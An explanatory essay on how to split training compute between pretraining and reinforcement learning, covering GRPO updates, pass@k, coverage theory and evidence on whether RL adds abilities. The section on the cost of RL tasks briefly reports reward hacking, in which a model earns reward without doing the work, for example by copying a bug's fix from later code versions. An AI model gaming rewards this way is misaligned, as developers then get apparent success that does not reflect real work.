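# Pretraining versus Reinforcement Learning: How to Divide Resources, and Whether Base Models Need Basic Skills First

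## What does each stage of training do, and what has to be divided between them?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Later stages use far less data and train particular abilities. The last stage is increasingly often reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. All the stages draw on the same chips, money and staff. How to split those resources is an open question, as is whether a model should learn the components of a task before RL trains it on the whole task.

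### One word problem, four stages

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems with human-written solutions. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver must find how many each person eats. The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

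In pretraining, this problem and its solution would be a few lines in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. At each position, the model receives the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the text has reached "96 ÷ 16 =" and the model gives "6" a probability of 0.2. The error is −ln 0.2, about 1.6; at a probability of 0.8 it would be about 0.2. The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make "6" more likely in that context, and does the same for every other token on the page, including "Beth" and "cookies". The pretraining loss is the average error on text that the developer kept out of training, and lower is better. This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions or earn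 rewards.

Mid-training keeps the same objective and changes the data. The clearest public example is the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025), in which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues documented every stage of a model family. They pretrained their 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, then ran mid-training on 100-billion-token mixes rich in mathematics, code and question answering. The model would now see Beth's problem among thousands of similar ones with solutions. The term "mid-training" has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one of intermediate length with more specialised data. *OctoThinker* (2025) also counts preparing models for post-training among mid-training's aims. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning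 for that purpose, so a "base" model may already have seen many worked solutions.

Post-training covers everything after that. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a question together with an example answer. SFT uses the same error measure as pretraining, but developers usually count only the answer's tokens, so training on Beth's question makes the model more likely to produce "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" and the steps after it. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final number directly, without the written steps, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

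RL supplies no example answer. The model writes its own complete attempts, called rollouts, and a checker scores them. For mathematics, the checker that Ettinger and colleagues used compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm for turning scores into weight changes is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which, as Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, explains, compares several rollouts of the same problem with each other. Say the model makes eight attempts at Beth's problem and two of them end in 6. The group's mean reward is 0.25. In the Olmo 3 version of the algorithm each successful rollout then gets an "advantage" of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each failure gets −0.25. The update makes every token in the two successes more probable and every token in the six failures less so. (If all eight had failed, every advantage would be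 zero and the weights would stay put, which is why RL needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally.)

This provides much less information than SFT does. A rollout may run to thousands of tokens but receives only a single number, so its good and bad steps are rewarded alike. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. In Beth's problem, for example, a model that mistakenly adds the 4 and the 2 in the question also gets 6 and receives full reward.

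### Measuring what a model can do

The simplest measure is pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

At p = 0.05, pass@1 is 5%, pass@16 is 56% and pass@100 is 99.4%. If training raises p to 0.4, pass@1 increases eightfold, while pass@100 barely changes because it was already close to 100%. This kind of change is called amplification: solutions that the model could already produce become more likely, and no new ones appear. If p had been exactly zero before training, pass@k would have been zero for every k, and a rise to 5% would mean that the model had gained a solution it could not produce before. In practice the two cases can be hard to tell apart, since a model with p = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of failing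 all 100 attempts.

Because benchmark scores are averages over many problems, two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@100. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@100 is practically 100%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that replacing p in the formula with a measured success rate gives answers that are too low on average. The corrected method draws n samples, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that k of the n samples, drawn without replacement, include at least one correct one. With one success in 20 samples and k = 10, the uncorrected formula gives 40% and the corrected one gives 50%.

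A related idea, for a model that has not yet had RL, is coverage, which is how much probability the model gives to complete, correct solutions. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) draw responses from a reference distribution that contains good answers, and divide each response's probability under that distribution by its probability under the model. If the ratio is N or more, the model is unlikely to find that response within about N tries. Their "coverage profile" is the share of responses with a ratio of at least N, so a low value is good. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model makes N attempts and a scorer keeps the best. Whether coverage is necessary for RL is less well understood.

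Pretraining loss can fail to reflect this because it is an average, while coverage depends on the tail. A model that gives "12" a probability of 0.001 after "the number of cookies in a dozen is" will almost never write out Beth's solution in that form, but this barely affects an average over billions of tokens. In a graph-reasoning experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the model's average fit to the data improved steadily through training while coverage sometimes got worse. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that when a model was fine-tuned repeatedly on the same solutions, its success on one guess kept improving while its success within 100 guesses fell.

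A basic skill, which some papers call an "atomic skill" or a "primitive", is an ability that harder tasks build on. Beth's problem requires multiplying, dividing, knowing that a dozen is 12, and reading "shared equally" as division. Composition is combining such skills into a solution that no single skill provides. A model can have all four skills and still fail to combine them.

### What is scarce

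Both stages need compute, which is limited, but each also needs a resource of its own. Pretraining needs text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and projected that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* describes the field as now entering a regime where compute is abundant but good text is scarce. Models then train on the same corpus many times, and standard training eventually degrades. Extra pretraining compute should help less in this regime than it did when fresh text was plentiful.

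SFT and much of mid-training need worked solutions. People wrote the ones in GSM8K, but writing them by hand is slow and expensive, so developers now generate many of them with other models. This takes a lot of compute. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to produce synthetic data for post-training.

RL needs tasks with reliable checkers. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite an estimate from the company Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute per task during RL, so a faulty task can waste more money than it cost to buy. Their interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the work, for instance by looking up a bug's fix in later versions of the code.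 Tasks also become too easy as the model improves. For their 7-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues dropped every problem that it already solved in more than five of eight attempts, and their final RL set held about 105,000 prompts. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered SFT more practical when good solutions are easy to produce but a trustworthy checker is not.

### Counting compute

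Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Running a model with N parameters forward over one token takes about 2N FLOPs, and computing the weight changes takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOPs. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, the total is roughly 10^24 FLOPs.

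RL uses compute to generate its training data as well as to train on it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count 2N FLOPs to generate each rollout token and 6N to train on it, for a total of 8N. The total rises to 10N if the recipe also runs a reference model, a fixed copy used to limit how far the trained model drifts.

RL was a very small part of Olmo 3's training by that measure, but not by others. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy use and GPU-hours for each stage, and the number of tokens that passed through the RL trainer (about 18.7 billion for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model). Applying the two formulas to the token counts gives the first row below.

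| Olmo 3 32B Think | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLOPs (estimate) | 1.06 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.45% |
| Data-centre energy | 1,423 MWh | 98 MWh | 6.9% |
| GPU-hours | 1,050,000 | 95,900 | 9.1% |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 20. Some of that gap may be undercounting, because the team discarded rollouts that carried no signal and the trainer's token count would not include them. But undercounting could explain the whole gap only if they discarded about 75 tokens for each one they kept. Most of the gap comes from how the chips spend their time. In pretraining, the whole text already exists, so a GPU can process its tokens in parallel, whereas a rollout must be generated one token at a time. Ettinger and colleagues report that in a representative run, each step took 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. Adding more machines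 for generation helps only up to a point, because the longest rollouts hold up the rest.

RL takes up a larger share of calendar time than of compute. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 44 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, and the team later extended its best RL run by 21 days on 224 GPUs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as demanding in time more than in total compute. RL's share of compute also rises when experiments are counted. It took about 8% of the GPU-hours in the final Olmo 3 training runs, but 17% once Morrison and colleagues included failed runs and trials.

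The RL share, the fraction of total training compute that goes to RL, is hard to interpret without knowing the unit and what the total includes. Olmo 3 is also a modest case compared with Anthropic and OpenAI. Lambert cites an estimate that post-training now takes over half of their combined compute, and gives long tasks and model-based graders as reasons. In a production run at Microsoft AI, the median rollout lasted 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering. The RL budget is further divided between rollouts, weight updates and scoring. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that a larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer rollouts and updates.

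### Two linked questions and three positions

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between the stages and what the model should be able to do when RL starts. These decisions depend on each other. In the mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), better pretraining raises the fraction of the fine-tuning budget that should go to RL instead of SFT.

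One position is to build the strongest base model possible. On this view, RL mostly amplifies what the base model can already do, so pretraining limits what the final model can achieve, and money spent there improves the results of every later stage. Beth's problem needs no special preparation, because a good enough base model will already solve it some of the time. The position is weaker if RL can produce solutions the base model lacked, or if training text runs short.

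A second position is to teach the basic skills first and then use RL to combine them. The developer uses mid-training or SFT to make sure the model can multiply, divide and convert dozens before RL begins. Shen and colleagues cite work arguing that RL does compose pretrained skills into new ones. The approach assumes that someone can name the right skills beforehand, which is easy for the cookie problem but much harder for running a software project.

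The third position is to move to learning from experience early. Its advocates point to AlphaZero, the game-playing system that dropped its predecessor's imitation of human games and became stronger through self-play alone. This is harder with language. Shen and colleagues consider an experience-only approach impractical for now, because the number of possible outputs is huge and a randomly initialised model would almost never earn a reward. In practice, the position therefore amounts to shortening pretraining and starting RL earlier, and whether that works depends on how weak a model RL can start from.

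## Why does RL need a model that already succeeds sometimes?

RL improves a language model by comparing its successful attempts with its failed ones. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. If one in a thousand succeeds, the developer must run about a thousand attempts to get one useful comparison. Whether a model is strong enough to start RL therefore depends on how often it already succeeds by chance, and a small change in basic skill can change that rate enormously.

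### One GRPO update

In the cookie example, each rollout's advantage was its reward, 1 or 0, minus the group's average. That is the Olmo 3 version of GRPO. The standard version, which *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) sets out, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation.

The size of the advantage determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of a rollout's tokens. Once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction since the rollout was sampled, a clipping rule removes the incentive to push it further. The numbers for groups of eight are as follows.

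| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Strength of the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) derives the weight on each success as the square root of the ratio of wrong to right rollouts, so a lone success gets a large weight. The large weight helps if the success came from sound reasoning, but does harm if it was a fluke, such as reaching 6 cookies by adding the 4 and the 2.

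The last column comes from a proof in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). With k successes among G rollouts, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average weight change that would make a success more likely and the average change that would make a failure more likely. The multiplier is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail.

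When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no information about how to solve its problem. Penalizing all eight would not help much, because it would move probability onto everything else the model might write, nearly all of which is also wrong. The weights may still change because some recipes add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and because successes on other problems in the same batch change weights that all problems share.

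Problems that the model always solves also provide no training signal. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural curriculum because it concentrates training on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from problems well beyond its ability, however valuable it would be to learn to solve them.

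This can affect a large part of a training set. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems on which a whole group of attempts almost always fails the "dead zone". Plain GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set of problems within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO at many points in training and reports a correlation of −0.86 between performance and the share of problems on which every rollout failed. This correlation is hard to interpret because a weaker model would fail more often and score lower even if the lost signal did not matter.

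Several variants of GRPO try to address wasted groups, in which every attempt earns the same reward. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that one variant, DAPO, detects these groups and samples again. This keeps them out of the update, but if the model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, resampling will rarely find the solution. Another variant, RL-ZVP, computes advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. The weights then still update on these groups, but uncertainty alone doesn't indicate which answer is right.

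### How success falls with the number of steps

Suppose a task has T steps, the model gets each one right with probability P, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If the steps are independent, a rollout succeeds with probability P^T, so the first success takes 1/P^T rollouts on average.

| P, chance of each step | Success rate, T = 10 | Expected rollouts, T = 10 | Expected rollouts, T = 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
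| 0.5 | 0.098% | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 165 | 1.2 × 10^11 |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 2.9 | 194 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 1.1 | 1.7 |

For a ten-step task, raising P from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the expected number of rollouts needed for one success from 1,024 to about 3, a factor of 357. Even raising P to 0.6 cuts it more than sixfold, because the improvement applies at every step: multiplying P by 1.2 multiplies the success rate by 1.2^10, or about 6.2. With GRPO groups of eight rollouts, only about one group in 128 contains a success when P is 0.5, while 97% of groups contain both successes and failures when P is 0.9.

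Further gains in per-step reliability matter more on longer tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the average number of rollouts needed for one success from about 2.9 to 1.1 on a ten-step task, and from about 194 to 1.7 on a fifty-step task. A model whose basic skills are good enough for RL on school mathematics may therefore be far too unreliable for RL on a long software project.

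The factor of 357 applies only to the wait for the first success. The saving over a whole training run is smaller, because RL raises P once successes appear, and later successes come faster. The formula also explains why it helps to give the model part of the answer. *Max Out GRPO Signal* does this by supplying the opening of a reference solution. With P at 0.5, supplying the first five of ten steps raises the chance of finishing correctly from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 32. In the paper's experiments, supplying the opening made a substantial fraction of the dead-zone problems learnable.

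Success rates on real tasks can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. A model that checks its work can fix mistakes, so it may succeed more often than P^T. Steps also differ in difficulty, and one very hard step can matter more than nine easy ones. The formula's most important omission is that the model must also know which step comes next. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit (with 10 wrapping round to 0). Each model performed either operation almost perfectly alone. The formula predicts that chains of two to four operations would be easy, yet none of three models solved any of 150 held-out chains in 64 attempts each.

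Qu then ran 150 GRPO updates on each model. Two stayed at zero, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, rose to an average success rate of 48% over three runs. According to its training logs, Gemma could improve because it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL. A zero on a test set therefore does not prove that RL will fail, because RL depends on whether the model ever succeeds on the problems it trains on. The models had under two billion parameters and the task was artificial, so the thresholds will not carry over to large models, but the result matches the prediction from the update rule.

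### Does a cleverer algorithm remove the need?

A better search method might find good solutions that the base model almost never produces. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) studied how much better search could help in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. In their set-up, an algorithm can request responses from a language model and rewards from a checker, and they count the two kinds of request separately. The goal is a model whose reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model, is close to the best possible.

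The coverage coefficient compares the base model with the ideal final model. For each possible response, divide its probability under the ideal model by its probability under the base model; the coefficient is the largest of these ratios. Suppose the ideal model nearly always gives one particular answer, and the base model gives it with probability 1/1,024. The coefficient is then about 1,024, which is also the average number of attempts the base model needs to produce that answer.

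Their main theorem gives a lower bound on computation. Any algorithm in this set-up must draw at least roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient, unless it requests rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible for text. The drift penalty limits how high this bound can be, because a strong penalty keeps the ideal model close to the base model. The proof uses a case in which a single good response is hidden among a huge number of others. An algorithm can search for it by trying different settings of the model's parameters, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Otherwise, it has to keep sampling until the response turns up.

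However, poor coverage does not have to mean more reward checks. An earlier algorithm, XPO, deliberately seeks out informative responses, and the number of checks it needs does not depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few checks, and it runs in reasonable time when coverage is good. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but requests rewards only for pairs that differ enough from those it has already scored. It then fits a model of the reward and uses it to choose among further samples. The number of samples still grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, so the method reduces checking but not generation. This would be most useful when each check takes a lot of resources, for example when a formal proof checker takes a long time to run.

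Exploring step by step can do much better. Under stronger assumptions about the ideal model, Foster and colleagues prove that the relevant quantity becomes coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. In the ten-step task with P = 0.5, finding a complete solution takes 1,024 attempts on average, but an algorithm that could judge each step before going on would need about two tries per step, or 20 in all.

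The theorem applies to a simplified model in which training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, and it describes the worst case for a single prompt. Training on thousands of problems of varying difficulty may do better, because skills learned on easier problems can make the model more likely to solve a harder one. The floor therefore does not rule out progress on problems where the base model starts with a success rate of zero, but it does mean that a better exploration rule cannot, in general, make up for a base model that almost never produces a good answer.

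### Why predicting text creates coverage

Pretraining doesn't score complete solutions, yet it produces models that solve many problems some of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the logarithm in the pretraining loss. Suppose a response in the training data is 1,000 times less likely under the model than under the process that generated the data. That response adds ln 1,000, about 6.9, to the model's excess loss. If many responses were like this, the model would fit the data badly, and training would change the weights to improve the fit. Minimising the loss therefore tends to remove severe gaps in coverage, even though the objective doesn't explicitly target them.

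The theorem sets an upper bound on the share of responses that the model covers poorly. The bound falls with more training data and rises with the complexity of the model family. For rich model families, it also falls as the number of allowed attempts, N, increases. In this sense, coverage improves faster than the loss does.

Loss is a poor guide to how many attempts a model needs to succeed, because tiny errors on each token of a long response add up to a large total even if the model would produce a good response fairly often. The standard conversion from loss to attempts can therefore give far too high an estimate. It sets the number of attempts, N, at about e^(D/ε), where D is the model's total divergence from the data per response and ε is the acceptable shortfall in success. With D = 10 and ε = 0.1, N is e^100, or about 10^43. In Chen and colleagues' graph-reasoning experiment, the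 divergence grew in proportion to the length of the problem, whereas coverage at the end of training did not depend on length.

In an extreme case, one kind of answer makes up 0.01% of the true distribution and by chance never appears in the training data. The best-fitting model may give it a probability of zero, which makes the expected loss infinite even though the model still covers the other 99.99%.

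Coverage can also worsen while the loss improves, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best starting point for RL. Chen and colleagues propose choosing a checkpoint by tournament instead. For each pair of candidates, they count how many held-out responses are at least N times more likely under one model than under the other, then select the candidate whose worst result across its pairs is best. In their experiment, checkpoints chosen this way had higher pass@N than the one with the lowest divergence. Measuring pass@k directly on the RL problems would be simpler where a checker exists.

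The theory assumes that the model family can represent the true distribution, that training finds the best fit, and that pretraining and post-training draw their prompts from the same distribution. For the simplest training method, stochastic gradient descent, Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can still get worse with length unless the method rescales its updates. Most importantly, the training data must contain good solutions. If the data answer some type of question correctly 10% of the time, a model that covers the data also covers correct answers, but needs about ten times as many attempts. If the data contain no correct answers, next-token prediction is unlikely to produce them. This is the theoretical case for mid-training on worked solutions, because ordinary web text contains few of them for the hardest tasks.

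### How much can a pass/fail reward teach?

Even with good coverage, RL might learn too slowly to be worth the compute, as the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the site of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Ord measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

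In pretraining, the model learns from every token. It could learn at most about 16 bits from each one, which is the information needed to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Since a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, Ord estimates that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In RL with a pass/fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for a whole rollout. Ord estimates that rollouts in the first generation of reasoning models ran to more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a rollout takes about a million output tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, Ord estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

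A rollout provides the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If success is very rare, another failure is expected and carries almost no information. In the ten-step task, a rollout carries about 0.011 bits if the model completes each step with probability P = 0.5. Better basic skills that raise P to 0.9 increase this to 0.93 bits, more than 80 times as much.

The same measure gives a rough idea of when to use worked solutions instead of RL. A correct solution that the model would have found with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. At P = 0.5, where p is about 0.001, that is 10 bits, about 900 times as much as one scored rollout. At P = 0.9, where p is about 0.35, it is 1.5 bits, less than twice as much. The comparison assumes only one correct solution and ignores what each kind of data costs. Still, the gap is so large when p is small that showing the model solutions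 first is clearly better if they are available. Once the model succeeds about a third of the time, most of that advantage is gone.

Denser rewards can provide more information per attempt. Ord notes that a reward with many intermediate levels could carry more than one bit, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Separate checks on each of ten steps could provide up to ten bits and would also show where an attempt went wrong, but it is difficult to build step checks that a model cannot exploit. Shorter tasks also provide more bits per token, but they give no practice at sustaining work over a long project. A model may also already be good at them, and then each success teaches it little.

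Another reply is to accept the count but dispute what it means. Most of what a model learns from a token of web text has nothing to do with solving Beth's problem, whereas all the information in a reward is about success. Ord makes this point too, with the example of a model learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops the point further. It notes that RL often produces strong gains within tens of updates, which would be impossible if only the number of bits mattered, and argues that in pretraining the signal about any one task is drowned out by the signal about everything else.

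The essay also cites RL's advantage over repeated SFT on the model's own successful attempts, even though SFT has a target for every token. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model wrote those attempts. The only new information is that the checker accepted them, which is the same single bit that RL receives. RL may win because it also learns from the failures.

Experiments on how much of a model RL needs to change give better evidence. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines compared ordinary training of all the weights with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For RL on mathematics, the smallest version of LoRA did as well as full training. They had expected this from a count of information like Ord's. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so at one bit per attempt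 it could provide at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest LoRA for that model has 3 million parameters.

Schulman and Thinking Machines also explain this limit. A rollout determines the direction in which the weights could move, but the reward affects only how far they move and whether they go forwards or backwards. A long list of weight changes therefore contains only one number's worth of information about the task. They add that this may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. An algorithm that also learned to predict the results of its actions could learn much more from each rollout. If a model earns no reward at the start, it gets no information and learns nothing.

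In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) pushed the idea much further by training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, RL raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Part of RL's gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since they elsewhere list the same untrained model at 88%. Their results on harder problems are more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the model scored 40.3% before RL, 50.1% with 13 numbers trained and 55.2% with all its parameters trained.

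So a change of a few bytes can make a large difference, which supports the view that RL's bits are valuable. It is also strong evidence of how much the model could already do, because 26 bytes is too small to hold the rules of algebra. Finding the right bytes took far more than 26 bytes of feedback, since the GSM8K recipe used about 90,000 scored attempts. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) report that running RL directly on so few parameters often works poorly because rewards are sparse. They instead train a larger set of weights first and then compress the result to a few kilobytes.

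The 2026 reply to Ord concedes that RL works when the behaviour that earns the reward is only a few bits away from what the base model already does, and that RL could not teach a language from scratch. Mid-training therefore has to make success reasonably common before RL begins and bring the model closer to the rewarded behaviour.

The two essays disagree about how broadly RL improves a model. Ord suspects that RL's low information rate will limit its generality, so that models improve on the tasks developers choose and much less on others. The reply agrees that RL does not generalise far by itself, but argues that pretraining does not either, and only appears to because its text covers almost every subject. If the reply is right, developers could make RL broader by training on more kinds of task, but each new kind would need its own problems and checker, and a model that already succeeds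 at it occasionally.

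## Does RL add abilities to existing language models, or only make them more reliable?

To test whether RL adds abilities or only amplifies existing ones, researchers usually compare pass@k at a large k before and after training. If the trained model's lead on a single attempt vanishes as both models get more attempts, that suggests RL only amplified existing abilities. If part of the lead remains, RL has probably added abilities.

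### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on public models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version trained with GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Each pair got the same prompts, without worked examples, on six benchmarks. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on two school competitions, AMC and AIME.

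At k = 1 the RL-trained models were ahead, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its RL-trained version. Coding models and models that reason about images followed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues received a best paper runner-up award at the NeurIPS conference for this work, and much of the later research responds to it.

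They also ran RL themselves on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 problems from a harder collection called Omni-MATH, and tested the model on held-out problems throughout training.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
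| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. With three other RL algorithms (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++), pass@256 on Omni-MATH was 69.2% to 69.7%, level with the base model or slightly above it. So the finding that RL does not expand the set of problems a model can solve is more robust than the finding that RL shrinks that set, which depends on the algorithm and the length of training.

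Averages can hide problems that only the RL-trained model solves, so Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a subset of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained one solved 20. The RL-trained model solved one coding problem that the starting model had missed, but missed four that the starting model had solved.

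Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would have written the RL-trained model's solutions itself. They measured the solutions' perplexity under the base model, which is e raised to the average error per token. It was low, meaning that the base model gave the solutions' tokens high probability on average. This evidence is weaker than it seems, both because they used only two problems and because an average can hide a single very unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one unusual step whose first token has a probability of one in a million. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only 1.4%, even though the base model would almost never take the step.

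Unlike RL in these experiments, distillation, which is SFT on solutions from a stronger model, did add new abilities. A Qwen model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model on pass@k across the whole range of k. Pass@k can therefore reveal new abilities when training adds them.

### What a pass@k comparison can miss

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing seems to have helped both models about equally, and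 it can't explain the coding results, because code has to pass a set of tests.

Even at these values of k, sampling can miss rare successes, since a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%. Pass@k also measures only whether a model solves a problem, not how. If RL taught a model an elegant method for a problem it could already solve by trial and error, pass@256 would not change.

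RL may also appear to add abilities when it has only taught the model to ignore a prompt that suited it badly. In 100-step runs, *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found large apparent gains at high k when the starting model had to answer without its usual thinking format. With that format and a longer token limit, the starting model came close to the RL-trained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar complaint about several well-known RL results. They argue that an RL-trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples.

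Those errors make RL look better than it is, but one built into the training objective makes it look worse. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that most ordinary RL training is on problems that cannot raise pass@256. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its success rate is probably near 1/8, and its pass@256 is already indistinguishable from 100%. Further training on that problem can only make the model favour some correct solutions over others, which can make it lose solutions to other problems. We would therefore expect average pass@256 to fall even if RL were also teaching the model something new.

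Their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B support this. Between the 5th and the 20th pass over the MATH training set, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable. They then updated the model only on problems where every rollout had failed, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With no successes to reinforce, these updates presumably worked by making the failed attempts less likely, which plain GRPO does not do when a whole group fails.

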